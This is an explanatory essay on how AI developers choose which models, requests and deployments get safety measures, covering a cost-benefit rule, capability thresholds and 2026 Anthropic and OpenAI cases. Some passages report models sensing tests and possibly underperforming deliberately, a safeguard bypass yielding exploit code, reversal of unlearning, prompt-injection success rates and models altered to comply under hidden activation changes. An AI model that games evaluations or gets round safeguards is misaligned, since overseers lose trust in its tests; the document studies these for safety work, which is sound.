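# How AI developers decide which models, requests and behaviours need a given safety measure

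## What has to be decided, and how to define benefit

Developers of large AI models add safety measures to a model's training or operation to reduce a harmful behaviour or make misuse harder. A measure may be a filter that stops dangerous requests, an adjustment to the model's internal workings while it runs, or an extra round of training. Each measure costs money, slows the model or makes it less useful, and one that prevents a lot of harm in one model or product may prevent almost none in another. Developers therefore have to choose where to apply each measure, usually before they know how well it will work there.

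In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a classifier, an automated filter that could block dangerous biology requests. It had to decide which of its models should run behind the filter and how much of biology the filter should cover. Its tests had indicated that one model, Claude Fable 5, could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. The same knowledge is useful in medicine. Makers of live vaccines grow the pathogens they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests at launch because refining the classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. People asking about their lab results could therefore be diverted to Opus 5, an Anthropic model with less biological ability. In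 August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier, which cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's own tests. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

### What the measures are and what they cost

A safety classifier is a separate automated system that labels requests or outputs as allowed or blocked. When it blocks a request, the developer can refuse the request or pass it to a less capable model, which is known as fallback. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, so harmless requests are affected too. The classifiers use computing power and produce false positives, which are harmless cases that they block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and led to refusals in a further 0.38% of ordinary conversations, in a sample of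 5,000.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced both compute and false positives by placing classifiers in sequence. The first uses little compute and checks every exchange. It passes only suspicious ones, about a tenth of the traffic in one version, to a slower and more accurate classifier. In the final version, the first classifier is a probe, a small classifier that processes the model's internal activations. The model computes these numbers anyway as it processes text, so the probe adds almost no compute. When the researchers let this system label live traffic without acting on it, it flagged 0.05%. Fallback makes a false positive less disruptive because the user still gets an answer of some kind, but some inconvenience remains. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the conversation pauses if the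 user has turned off automatic switching, and the company bills for requests that its biology classifier stops before the model has written anything.

To steer a model, the developer looks for a direction in its activations that goes with some behaviour, for instance by comparing activations from responses that flatter the user with activations from responses that do not. The developer then adds or subtracts that fixed direction while the model runs. This takes little extra computation. The main drawback is side effects, meaning any unwanted changes that a measure causes, such as lost ability, delay or refusal of harmless requests. Steering alters every response the developer applies it to, including those in which the model would have behaved well, and the same direction may also affect other behaviours. Because steering produces no visible refusal, these changes can be harder to notice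 than a blocked request.

A training change alters the model itself. The developer may train it to refuse harmful requests, or remove dangerous material from the data it learns from. In inoculation prompting, the developer asks for an unwanted behaviour in the training prompts so that the model shows less of it when nobody asks. The developer pays for most of this once, but the change affects every user of the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off here between safety and usefulness, because abilities such as strong coding are valuable to legitimate customers but could also help with cyberattacks. Training on one narrow task can also change how the model behaves on others. The report cites models that gave malicious advice on quite different topics after researchers had trained them to write insecure code.

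The measure partly determines what the developer selects. The developer can select a model or a deployment (a model in a particular product with its own users), as Anthropic did when it put Fable 5 behind a broad biology filter. It can select requests or users, which suits a classifier because the classifier already reads each request. It can also select behaviours. A steering direction that reduces flattery may do nothing about deception, so the developer has to decide which behaviours to steer.

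### Benefit as a comparison

For any of these choices, benefit is the harm that occurs without the measure minus the harm that occurs with it, in the same cases. Either figure alone is misleading. Suppose a developer steers two models, and the rate of harmful answers to test prompts falls from 30% to 6% in the first but stays at 2% in the second. Steering removed four fifths of the harm in the first model and none in the second, but comparing only the rates afterwards would make it seem to have worked better on the second.

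Developers have an advantage over doctors in making this comparison because they can run the same prompt twice, once with the measure and once without. Inoue (2025) points out in *The High-benefit Approach* that nobody can observe a treatment's effect on a single patient, because each patient receives only one treatment. But rerunning a prompt doesn't show what happens outside the model, such as whether a person whose request the classifier blocked gave up, tried different wording or went to another company's product.

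*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might include that outside world. Its example is an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer estimates the risk if the assistant is not released, if it is released without safeguards, and if it is released with them. For the last estimate, the developer pays a red team, a group of people who try to get past the safeguards, and records how many harmful requests they fulfil in a given time. It then estimates how many novices would be willing to spend that long.

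Suppose the estimated expected harm is 10 units a year without the release, 30 with the release but no safeguards, and 12 with the release and safeguards. Clymer and colleagues take the 2-unit difference between 12 and 10 as their main result, since it shows how much risk the release adds. The benefit of the safeguards is the 18-unit difference between 30 and 12, which is the figure to weigh against their drawbacks.

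### Risk signals and benefit signals

Before applying a safety measure, a developer has to rely on signals of risk and benefit. A risk signal predicts how often harm will occur if nothing is done to prevent it. A benefit signal predicts how much the measure will reduce that harm. For example, a model's high score on a test of biological knowledge is a risk signal, but it doesn't predict whether a particular classifier will catch the dangerous requests the model receives.

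Medicine has long had names for this distinction. *Understanding Prognostic versus Predictive Biomarkers* (FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, 2016) separates prognostic markers, which identify patients likely to do well or badly, from predictive markers, which identify patients likely to respond differently to a treatment. The group warns that studies of treated patients alone generally cannot show whether a marker is prognostic, predictive or both. If treated patients with a marker live longer than treated patients without it, the drug may work better for them, or they may have a milder disease and would have lived longer on any therapy. Telling these explanations apart requires a comparison group that was untreated or treated differently.

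Predictive markers can also identify likely harm. *Predictive Biomarker* (FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, 2016) gives the example of a gene variant that identifies HIV patients at risk of severe skin reactions to the drug abacavir. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be an advance sign that steering will damage a particular model's reasoning.

### The decision rule

Four quantities determine whether a measure is worth applying to a group of cases. Let r be the rate at which harm occurs without the measure, e the fraction of that harm which the measure prevents, H the cost of one harm, and c the cost of the measure per case, side effects included. The developer should apply the measure when

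r × e × H > c

The left-hand side is the average value of the harm prevented per case. The developer bears c in every case in the group, including the great majority where nothing would have gone wrong.

Take H = 10,000 and c = 1, in whatever unit the developer uses for both, and compare two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate without the measure (r) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
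| Fraction prevented (e) | 10% | 90% |
| Harms per million cases without the measure | 1,000 | 200 |
| Harms prevented per million cases | 100 | 180 |
| Value of harm prevented per case | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Cost per case (c) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Net gain per case | 0 | 0.8 |

Group A is five times as risky as group B, but the measure only breaks even in group A, while it gains 0.8 per case in group B. A developer that ranked the groups by risk and could treat only one would wrongly choose group A.

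Dividing both sides by e × H gives the lowest harm rate at which the measure is worth applying, which is 1 in 1,000 for group A and 1 in 9,000 for group B. A measure is therefore worth applying to safer groups if it is more effective or has smaller drawbacks. If wrongly blocked requests were a classifier's only drawback, the fall in their rate from 0.38% to 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues report would lower this minimum harm rate by a factor of seven to eight.

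The same calculation applies in medicine. *Multivariable risk prediction can greatly enhance the statistical power* describes a hypothetical treatment that halves patients' five-year risk of the outcome it is meant to prevent, but causes three serious complications a year for every 1,000 people who take it. Over five years, that adds up to 15 complications per 1,000 people, or 1.5%. Halving a 3% risk also lowers it by 1.5 percentage points, so the treatment does net harm to patients whose risk is below 3%.

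### When a risk signal is good enough

If a measure prevents the same fraction of harm everywhere, e is constant and the riskiest group gains the most, so selecting by risk is a sensible shortcut. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* explains that in medicine, even when the relative reduction in risk is constant, the absolute reduction varies with patients' initial risk. Selecting by risk fails when e varies between groups, particularly when e is lowest where r is highest.

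Trials outside AI suggest that this happens often enough to matter. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed an experiment with more than 53,000 college students in New York, in which randomly chosen students received reminders to renew their financial aid. In 2017 the reminders raised on-time applications from 37% to 43%. The researchers estimated that sending reminders first to the students least likely to apply, as an administrator might well have done, would have worked very poorly. The best policy by their estimates gave priority to students with a middling chance of applying and put those with the lowest chance last. Reminders seem to help people who are already close to acting. Inoue describes a similar result from a reanalysis of a large blood-pressure trial. Intensive treatment reduced risk by 9.36 percentage points among patients selected by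 their estimated benefit, against 1.65 points among those selected for high blood pressure.

However, selecting people by a poor estimate of benefit may be no better than selecting them by a good estimate of risk. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) examined five randomised trials, on subjects from job training to class sizes. In most of them, people at higher risk benefited more on average, although much of the variation in benefit was unrelated to risk. Selecting by benefit did substantially better when the researchers simulated accurate estimates by giving their model part of the outcomes in advance. In most of the trials, though, the information available beforehand was not enough to estimate benefit accurately.

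### Three ways to get no benefit

The simplest case is harm that was already rare. If a model produces a harmful answer once in a million cases, even a perfect measure saves only 0.01 per case in the example above, against a cost of 1. *A standardized framework for risk-based assessment of treatment effect heterogeneity* reports a similar result in medicine, where patients at low risk of a heart attack gained negligible absolute benefit from taking one of two types of blood-pressure drug rather than the other.

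A measure may also leave the cause of the harm untouched. The makers of the melanoma drug vemurafenib ran their definitive trials only in patients whose tumours carried a particular mutation, because early evidence strongly indicated that the drug would not work in anyone else. A classifier that detects weapons questions will do little about a model that misleads its users unprompted. The cause can also be outside the developer's control. Bengio and colleagues discuss "unlearning", training methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Other researchers have reversed these methods by retraining the model on fewer than 100 examples. Against an attacker who can do this, e is close to zero, however well the model does in the developer's own tests.

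Finally, the same help may be available elsewhere. A classifier might stop 90% of dangerous requests on its developer's service and still prevent almost no harm if the people it turns away get equivalent help from another model. This is why Anthropic justified its biology filter by pointing to capabilities that attackers "could not find anywhere else". The benefit of fallback also depends on what the weaker model offers. Diverting requests from Fable 5 to Opus 5 would have achieved nothing if Opus 5 had offered the same help. Other models can catch up quickly. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

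This last argument is open to abuse, since every developer can point to the others. OpenAI acknowledges in its safety framework, in a passage reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), that a rival's release without comparable safeguards could limit how much its own safeguards reduce risk. It sets conditions on any response, including that its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) see a danger of a race to the bottom, because one company's weaker standard puts pressure on the rest to match it. A measure that brings no benefit when one company adopts it alone may bring considerable benefit when all of them do, which a calculation for a single company misses.

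### The quantity developers seldom know

Developers can measure much of c from their own traffic, as the figures for computation and refusals show. They can estimate r for behaviours that are common enough to appear in tests, but hardly for a rare catastrophe. H is often a matter of judgement, though outside data can at least bound it. For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that it causes about $500 billion of damage worldwide each year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

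Developers can seldom estimate e, the fraction of harm prevented in real use. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracting the harm that would have happened without AI. They also have to estimate how much access restrictions reduce this harm, a quantity close to e, and they judge the evidence for it the weakest in their cyber model. For biology, they found the evidence too thin to support any number. Bengio and colleagues also report important gaps in knowledge of how well safeguards work outside tests, partly because models change too fast for realistic evaluation.

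Red-team results are only a partial substitute. Cunningham and colleagues found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against an older classifier system and 2 in 226,000 against a newer one. This is good evidence that the newer system is harder to break, but it doesn't show how many real attackers would give up, which depends on their persistence. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who plant hidden instructions in the material a model reads succeed about half the time when they have ten tries. If the tries were independent, a defence that stopped 93% of single attempts would produce that result. Its e would be 93% against someone who tries once and about 50% against someone who tries ten times.

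To estimate e, the developer must also have tried the measure, with a comparison group, on cases like those it is deciding about. It can estimate r using only cases without the measure, which it has from the day it starts testing a model. Sharma and Wilder say risk-based selection is popular in public services for the same reason, as agencies hold years of records from before a programme began. Developers also mostly start from r, and some apply a measure as a precaution when their tests cannot rule out the danger.

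## Testing a model to see whether it needs the measure

Leading AI developers mostly choose which models get their strongest safeguards by testing what each model can do. They publish their rules in frontier safety frameworks, which are company policies for managing catastrophic risks. In its framework, a developer names a harm, such as help with making biological weapons, and sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which it says it will apply stronger measures. The developer then tests each new model and applies the measures if the model reaches the threshold or the tests cannot rule that out.

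*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes a complete rule of this kind, in which the developer sets one threshold for risk and another for how well safeguards must work once a model becomes dangerous. The developer uses risk modelling to show that safeguards meeting the second threshold keep the remaining risk acceptable, and pauses development or deployment if it cannot meet that threshold. The risk threshold corresponds to r in the decision rule and the safeguard threshold to e. A capability test helps only with r, and only in part, because it shows what a model could contribute to an attack but not how many people will attempt one.

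Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, produce and use known kinds of weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. A model crosses the CB-2 threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

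### How Anthropic allocated safeguards in 2026

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, are the same underlying model. Fable 5 is open to the public and runs behind classifiers for biology, cybersecurity and other subjects. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is open only to vetted partners. A capability test gives the same result for both, so their safeguards differ only because of who can use them.

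The strongest sign of CB-2 ability came from an exercise in planning a crop's defence against a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours for the task. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs outperformed all the specialist pairs. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI. However, all six pairs used the model, so the exercise had no comparison group, and with so few pairs, individual skill could have affected the result.

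Other tests found weaknesses. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it sometimes carried out plans after detecting flaws in them. In a separate trial with five teams, every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic decided that the model fell short of the CB-2 threshold, but called this a "much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It still applied the stronger measure, restricting Fable 5's use for biology, because it thought the model could already speed up the work of expert teams.

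Anthropic made a different choice for Opus 5 in July and gave it biology safeguards like those of Opus 4.8, although Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated biology tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that the model scored 0.59 on a set of virology questions that include images, compared with 0.56 for Mythos 5, 0.47 for Opus 4.8 and an average of 0.221 for human experts.

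The company's most concrete evidence for this choice was a protein-design experiment with three runs. In each run, a model had 24 hours and a budget of $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 had one run and delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. Opus 5 had two runs. It delivered 17 unranked designs in one, after dropping the requirement to avoid the second protein, and nothing in the other. Anthropic attributes the failures to Opus 5's tendency to get stuck checking its own work, which the company had also seen in other tasks, and argues that this makes the model a poor substitute for an expert on long, open-ended projects.

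This is weak support for the difference in safeguards. The runs used an early version of Opus 5, and a determined user might find instructions that stop the excessive checking. Anthropic also did no expert red-teaming or trials with human participants on Opus 5, reasoning that the model did not go beyond Mythos 5. But the clearest warning about Mythos 5 had come from exercises with human participants, so Anthropic judged Opus 5 to be weaker without running the tests most likely to show otherwise.

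The cybersecurity test ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in exploiting 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits, much closer to Mythos 5's 132 than to Opus 4.8's 2. Anthropic therefore gave it stronger cyber safeguards, like Fable 5's, except that it can look for vulnerabilities in source code, since this mostly helps defenders. Sonnet 5 produced no complete exploits, and its cyber safeguards are similar to those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this is because Sonnet 5's cyber ability is much lower.

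| Model | Virology score | Complete exploits | Biology safeguards | Cyber safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.47 | 2 | Classifiers for CB-1 misuse | Lighter than Fable 5's |
| Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 132 | Lifted for vetted users | Lifted for vetted users |
| Fable 5 | Same model as Mythos 5 | Same model as Mythos 5 | CB-1 classifiers plus broader ones | Strictest |
| Opus 5 | 0.59 | 99 | Similar to Opus 4.8's | Similar to Fable 5's, but source-code checks allowed |
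| Opus 5.5 | – | – | Similar to Fable 5's | Similar to Opus 5's |

Opus 5.5 does not get Opus 5's lighter treatment in biology. Like Fable 5, it passes requests in sensitive areas of biology to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* attributes the change to "increases in capabilities over Opus 5". It gives no scores, so users cannot tell whether Opus 5.5 improved on the automated tests or overcame the weakness that had kept Opus 5 below Mythos 5.

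### OpenAI's precautionary designations

Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened protections on new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons. Anthropic's model was Claude Opus 4, according to its *System card*. OpenAI did the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI treated the system as "High" in biology and chemistry, a level that triggers extra safeguards, although it had no definite evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

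In February 2026 OpenAI did the same in cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines High cyber capability as removing existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of important vulnerabilities. OpenAI had concluded from past incidents that severe attacks of these kinds require three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. It chose a benchmark for each skill and set a threshold on each.

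A model must pass all three benchmarks to be High, but passing them does not prove that it is, because the tests are easier than real attacks. One of them, for instance, uses a simulated network with no defenders to notice and interrupt the model. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, and OpenAI treated it as High because it could no longer rule out that the model was.

GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency. It scored 87% on the benchmark for that skill, and its successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 90%. That is a difference of only about three successes in 102 attempts, if both models made three attempts at each of the same 34 challenges. The consequences for users were larger. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, reports that OpenAI delayed full access for developers who wanted to build the model into their own software, and limited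 high-risk cybersecurity uses to vetted professionals. Paying ChatGPT users could still use the model for everyday programming.

OpenAI reached its next level, "Critical", with its model Astra. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet strengthened controls, according to Reuters in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September, in a post titled *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, found the post newly linked from OpenAI's site the next day. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities.

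### The case for precaution, and its limits

The argument for acting on inconclusive evidence follows from the decision rule once the developer is unsure what the model can do. Let p be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, B the value of the harm the measure would prevent if it does, and C the total cost of the measure. The developer should apply the measure when

p × B > C

If B is 1,000 times C, the measure is worth applying whenever p is above 0.1%. A test that lowers p from 30% to 3% is very informative, but it does not change the decision. Waiting for proof that a model needs the measure is also a poor strategy when the first proof may be a disaster. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* contrasts AI with older high-risk industries, which improved their safety practices by learning from accidents. Some harms from AI could be irreversible or global,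 which would leave little room to learn that way.

The main objection is that this treats an inconclusive test as a positive one. No test can bring p down to zero, and if the possible harm is large enough, no practical test can bring it low enough, so testing would not affect the decision. Anthropic's use of CB-1 comes close to this. The company treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities because it is more capable than models such as Sonnet 4.6, which the company had put in that category as a precaution. By this reasoning, every more capable model will go in the same category. Anthropic also says that when the safeguards are already in place, it may discuss in less detail whether a model has crossed the threshold.

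A developer can reduce this problem by deciding in advance what would count as ruling the danger out. OpenAI's earlier models failed at least one of the three cyber benchmarks, and the company did not treat them as High. "Cannot rule out" therefore meant that a model had passed specific tests, a narrower standard than the phrase suggests. The standard stays narrow only while some models fail those tests. Anthropic once used a set of automated tasks to rule out dangerous ability in AI research, but Opus 5 exceeded the thresholds on all but two of them. The company now relies mainly on its staff's experience with the model and on measures of how fast its research is progressing.

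Supporters of precaution can also point out that a developer can narrow or remove a measure later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology filter, but cannot undo a catastrophe. The Astra case supports them to some extent. OpenAI tightened its controls 25 days before it made the Critical designation, and if it had waited, it would have worked on the model without them during that time. But in Astra's case a firm designation followed the suspicion. People learn little about unnecessary precautions unless the developer later tests whether they were needed, and a developer whose safeguards are already running has little reason to do so.

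Even a very large possible harm cannot justify a measure that doesn't work, because a measure's benefit depends on the fraction of harm it prevents. Precaution makes most sense for a measure that has held up in testing and places few burdens on harmless users. It is a much weaker argument for a broad, untested filter.

### Comparing a model with what is already available

In June 2026 Anthropic had to decide how much it mattered that attackers could get the same help from sources other than Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and obtained several software vulnerabilities, along with code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report and placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

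Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight could produce the same exploit demonstration. They included Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models, as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. Several could also find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and acknowledged that the classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

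The case against the new classifier is that, judging by the comparison, it has almost no benefit. Someone whom Fable 5 turns away can get the same demonstration from any of eight other models, while programmers with harmless requests are flagged more often. Anthropic's own proposal for rating the severity of such bypasses starts with "capability gain", meaning how much more a bypass lets a user do than existing tools already allow. This bypass would score low. The proposal also considers how many kinds of attack a bypass works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could discover it.

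One argument for the classifier is that the comparison covered only what the Amazon researchers had obtained. The same method might later have produced something more dangerous that the other models could not match. Anthropic also made the comparison itself, and its published account leaves out how much guidance the other models received. This matters because reproducing a known result can be easier than finding it. The classifier may also have had a political benefit. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had worked with it on the new safeguard, and users regained access to the model. If the classifier helped bring that about, its benefits to users may have far outweighed its drawbacks for them, even if it stopped no attacks.

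The new classifier therefore looks hard to justify as a way to prevent harm from the demonstrated exploit. It is easier to defend as a precaution against what the bypass might have led to, or as a condition for returning the model to its users. Anthropic published no estimate of how many more harmless requests the classifier flagged, so outsiders cannot judge whether the precaution was worthwhile.

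### Lighter testing for similar models

Comparing models can also reduce the amount of testing needed. Anthropic's earlier policy allowed it to skip further tests on any model that was not "notably more capable" than one it had already assessed. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* applies this rule to Opus 4.1, although the company ran some automated tests voluntarily. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, that model also did not advance the company's capability frontier. The approach makes sense when resources are limited, because a trial with expert participants costs far more than an automated test and is unlikely to change the decision for a weaker model.

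The European Union has a similar rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that developers can show they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. The code's safety and security chapter, published in 2025, sets lighter requirements for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on a particular risk. Broadly, the reference model must have gone through a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the chapter appeared, and the developer must know enough about it to make the comparison. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be at most negligibly higher, and the developer must know of no other difference likely to increase the risk. If the model qualifies, the developer does not have to bring in independent outside evaluators for that risk.

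The rule avoids repeating expensive work, but it relies on benchmarks to detect any increase in danger, and benchmarks can mislead. Opus 5's scores alone would suggest that it was about as capable in biology as Mythos 5, but Anthropic placed it lower because of an experiment outside the benchmarks. Benchmarks could also understate a model's ability, if it matches its predecessor on every one but is much better at the long projects they fail to capture. The code's condition about other known differences is meant to cover this case, but a developer that has done only the lighter tests is less likely to know of such differences.

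### How tests mislead

A test can underestimate a model if elicitation, the process of drawing out its full ability, is inadequate. On ExploitBench, prompting Opus 5 to keep trying when it stopped early raised its average from 9.62 to 10.14 of the 16 steps the benchmark records. Refusals can also hide ability. On an OpenAI test of practical laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.2-Thinking appeared to do worse than comparable models, but it had refused or only partly answered 30% of the questions. OpenAI therefore counts such responses as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic tests versions of its models without refusal training and reports the best score from several stages of training.

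These corrections deal with known causes of underperformance. They help less when nobody knows how to get a model to perform at its best, and Anthropic says that doing this in science is difficult and error-prone even for experts. Tests can also overestimate a model's abilities, as in OpenAI's simulated network, which had no defenders. A developer that uses the highest score from an unrealistically easy test will probably avoid missing a dangerous model, but will also restrict some that are not dangerous.

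A second difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that can tell may behave better than it would with real users, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Researchers can look for signs of awareness in a model's written reasoning, but it doesn't always appear there. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4.6 could often distinguish tests from real use even when it did not say so. Anthropic also found significant awareness in Mythos 5, which did not always express it.

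For Opus 5, Anthropic made some tests more realistic by using its own codebases and material from real sessions. It still found elevated awareness of being tested, though less than in some other recent models, and thought it unlikely that this had undermined its overall conclusions. It found no deliberate underperformance in its monitoring, but a model that can recognise a test without writing so may also underperform without leaving a written trace. Test awareness probably matters more for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability, because a high score shows that a model can do the task even if it knew about the test, while a model that behaves well under observation may not do so elsewhere.

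A model that behaves well on every prompt may still be easy to make misbehave. To demonstrate this, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, started from three small open-weight models, with 2 to 3 billion parameters each, that had learned to refuse harmful requests. They trained a version of each that still refused in normal use but complied when someone added a small, fixed change to its internal activations. This is the same kind of operation as steering, used here to remove a safeguard.

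The researchers compared the altered models with the originals using static audits, which observe a model without changing it. Refusal rates on direct harmful requests did not reveal the alteration, and adversarial prompts showed no consistent difference. A probe trained on the original models' activations separated refusals from harmful answers almost perfectly in both versions. The differences appeared in active tests. When the researchers searched for small changes to the activations that would produce harmful answers, they succeeded on 54% to 86% of prompts with the altered models, compared with 3% to 48% with the originals. Random changes of the same size succeeded on at most 12%. Retraining on harmful examples also broke the altered models within 5 steps, compared with 10 to 25 for the originals.

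Jiang and colleagues built this weakness in deliberately and do not claim that ordinary training produces it. They show that a static audit can miss it, but not how often it occurs. The weakness matters most for open-weight models, because users of a closed model normally cannot alter its activations or retrain it. A developer deciding whether a closed model needs a classifier therefore learns more from attacking the model through prompts than from this test.

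### Whether the measure suits the threshold

Better tests would still not show whether the safeguards are right for the danger the tests detect. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it is prepared to accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Companies also tended to promise to develop safety measures instead of specifying them in advance.

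If a company doesn't state its tolerance, outsiders can't work out how effective a classifier has to be when a model reaches a threshold. A framework may require "stronger safeguards" without specifying whether they must stop 50% of attacks or 99%. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that the scores also have limits. They rate written commitments, so a company may do more or less in practice than its score suggests, and the scoring involves judgement. The standard of comparison also comes partly from aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods.

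Capability evaluations by outsiders do not necessarily fill this gap. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, did not systematically assess whether the safeguards on a group of OpenAI models could withstand attempts to get round them, so it was uncertain whether they would stop a highly motivated user. There is more evidence about Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic's staff tried to break them, and Anthropic concluded that doing so was extremely difficult but possible. A safeguard threshold of the kind SaferAI's researchers want would set beforehand how much effort a successful attack must take, so that the safeguards could pass or fail such a test.

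## Screening many deployments with few test prompts

The tests in the previous section cover a model as its developer releases it. Companies that build products on the model then give it a system prompt (instructions it receives before every conversation) and connect it to tools such as web search. Some also fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples). Each combination is a separate deployment and may behave differently. A model with 100 system prompts, 10 sets of tools and 5 fine-tuned versions has 5,000 possible deployments, and sending 2,000 test prompts to each would take 10 million requests.

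Deployments of the same model can differ greatly in how easily they are jailbroken. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, ran Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, with 100 system prompts for ordinary uses, such as giving the model a persona, limiting it to one subject or adding safety rules. The attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial test prompts that draw a prohibited answer, ranged from 22% to 80%. A single figure for the model would have been far too high for some deployments and far too low for others.

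### What a clean test can show

If a developer tests a deployment n times, the trials are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A developer who sees no failures can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the rate could still be 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million uses.

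In the earlier worked example, the measure was worth applying to group B at harm rates above 1 in 9,000. Ruling out a rate that high would take about 27,000 trials without harm for every deployment.

The bound also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Sending 30 prompts ten times each produces 300 answers but covers only 30 ways of asking. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them better at drawing out harmful answers. Some rewordings changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama 3.1 8B's chance of giving a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with one rewording.

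Testing each request only once is also misleading. When a model answered 313 harmful requests once each, choosing the most likely next word at every step, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When researchers instead drew 10,000 random answers from it for each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For most of these requests, a single refusal showed only that a harmful answer was unlikely, and a popular product may receive the same request thousands of times.

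### Forecasting failures that the test is too small to contain

A developer can learn more from the same prompts by measuring how likely each one is to cause a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the probability p that a given prompt produces the harmful behaviour. Even when every answer in a test is harmless, p varies from prompt to prompt, and the highest values indicate how high p would get in a larger set of prompts.

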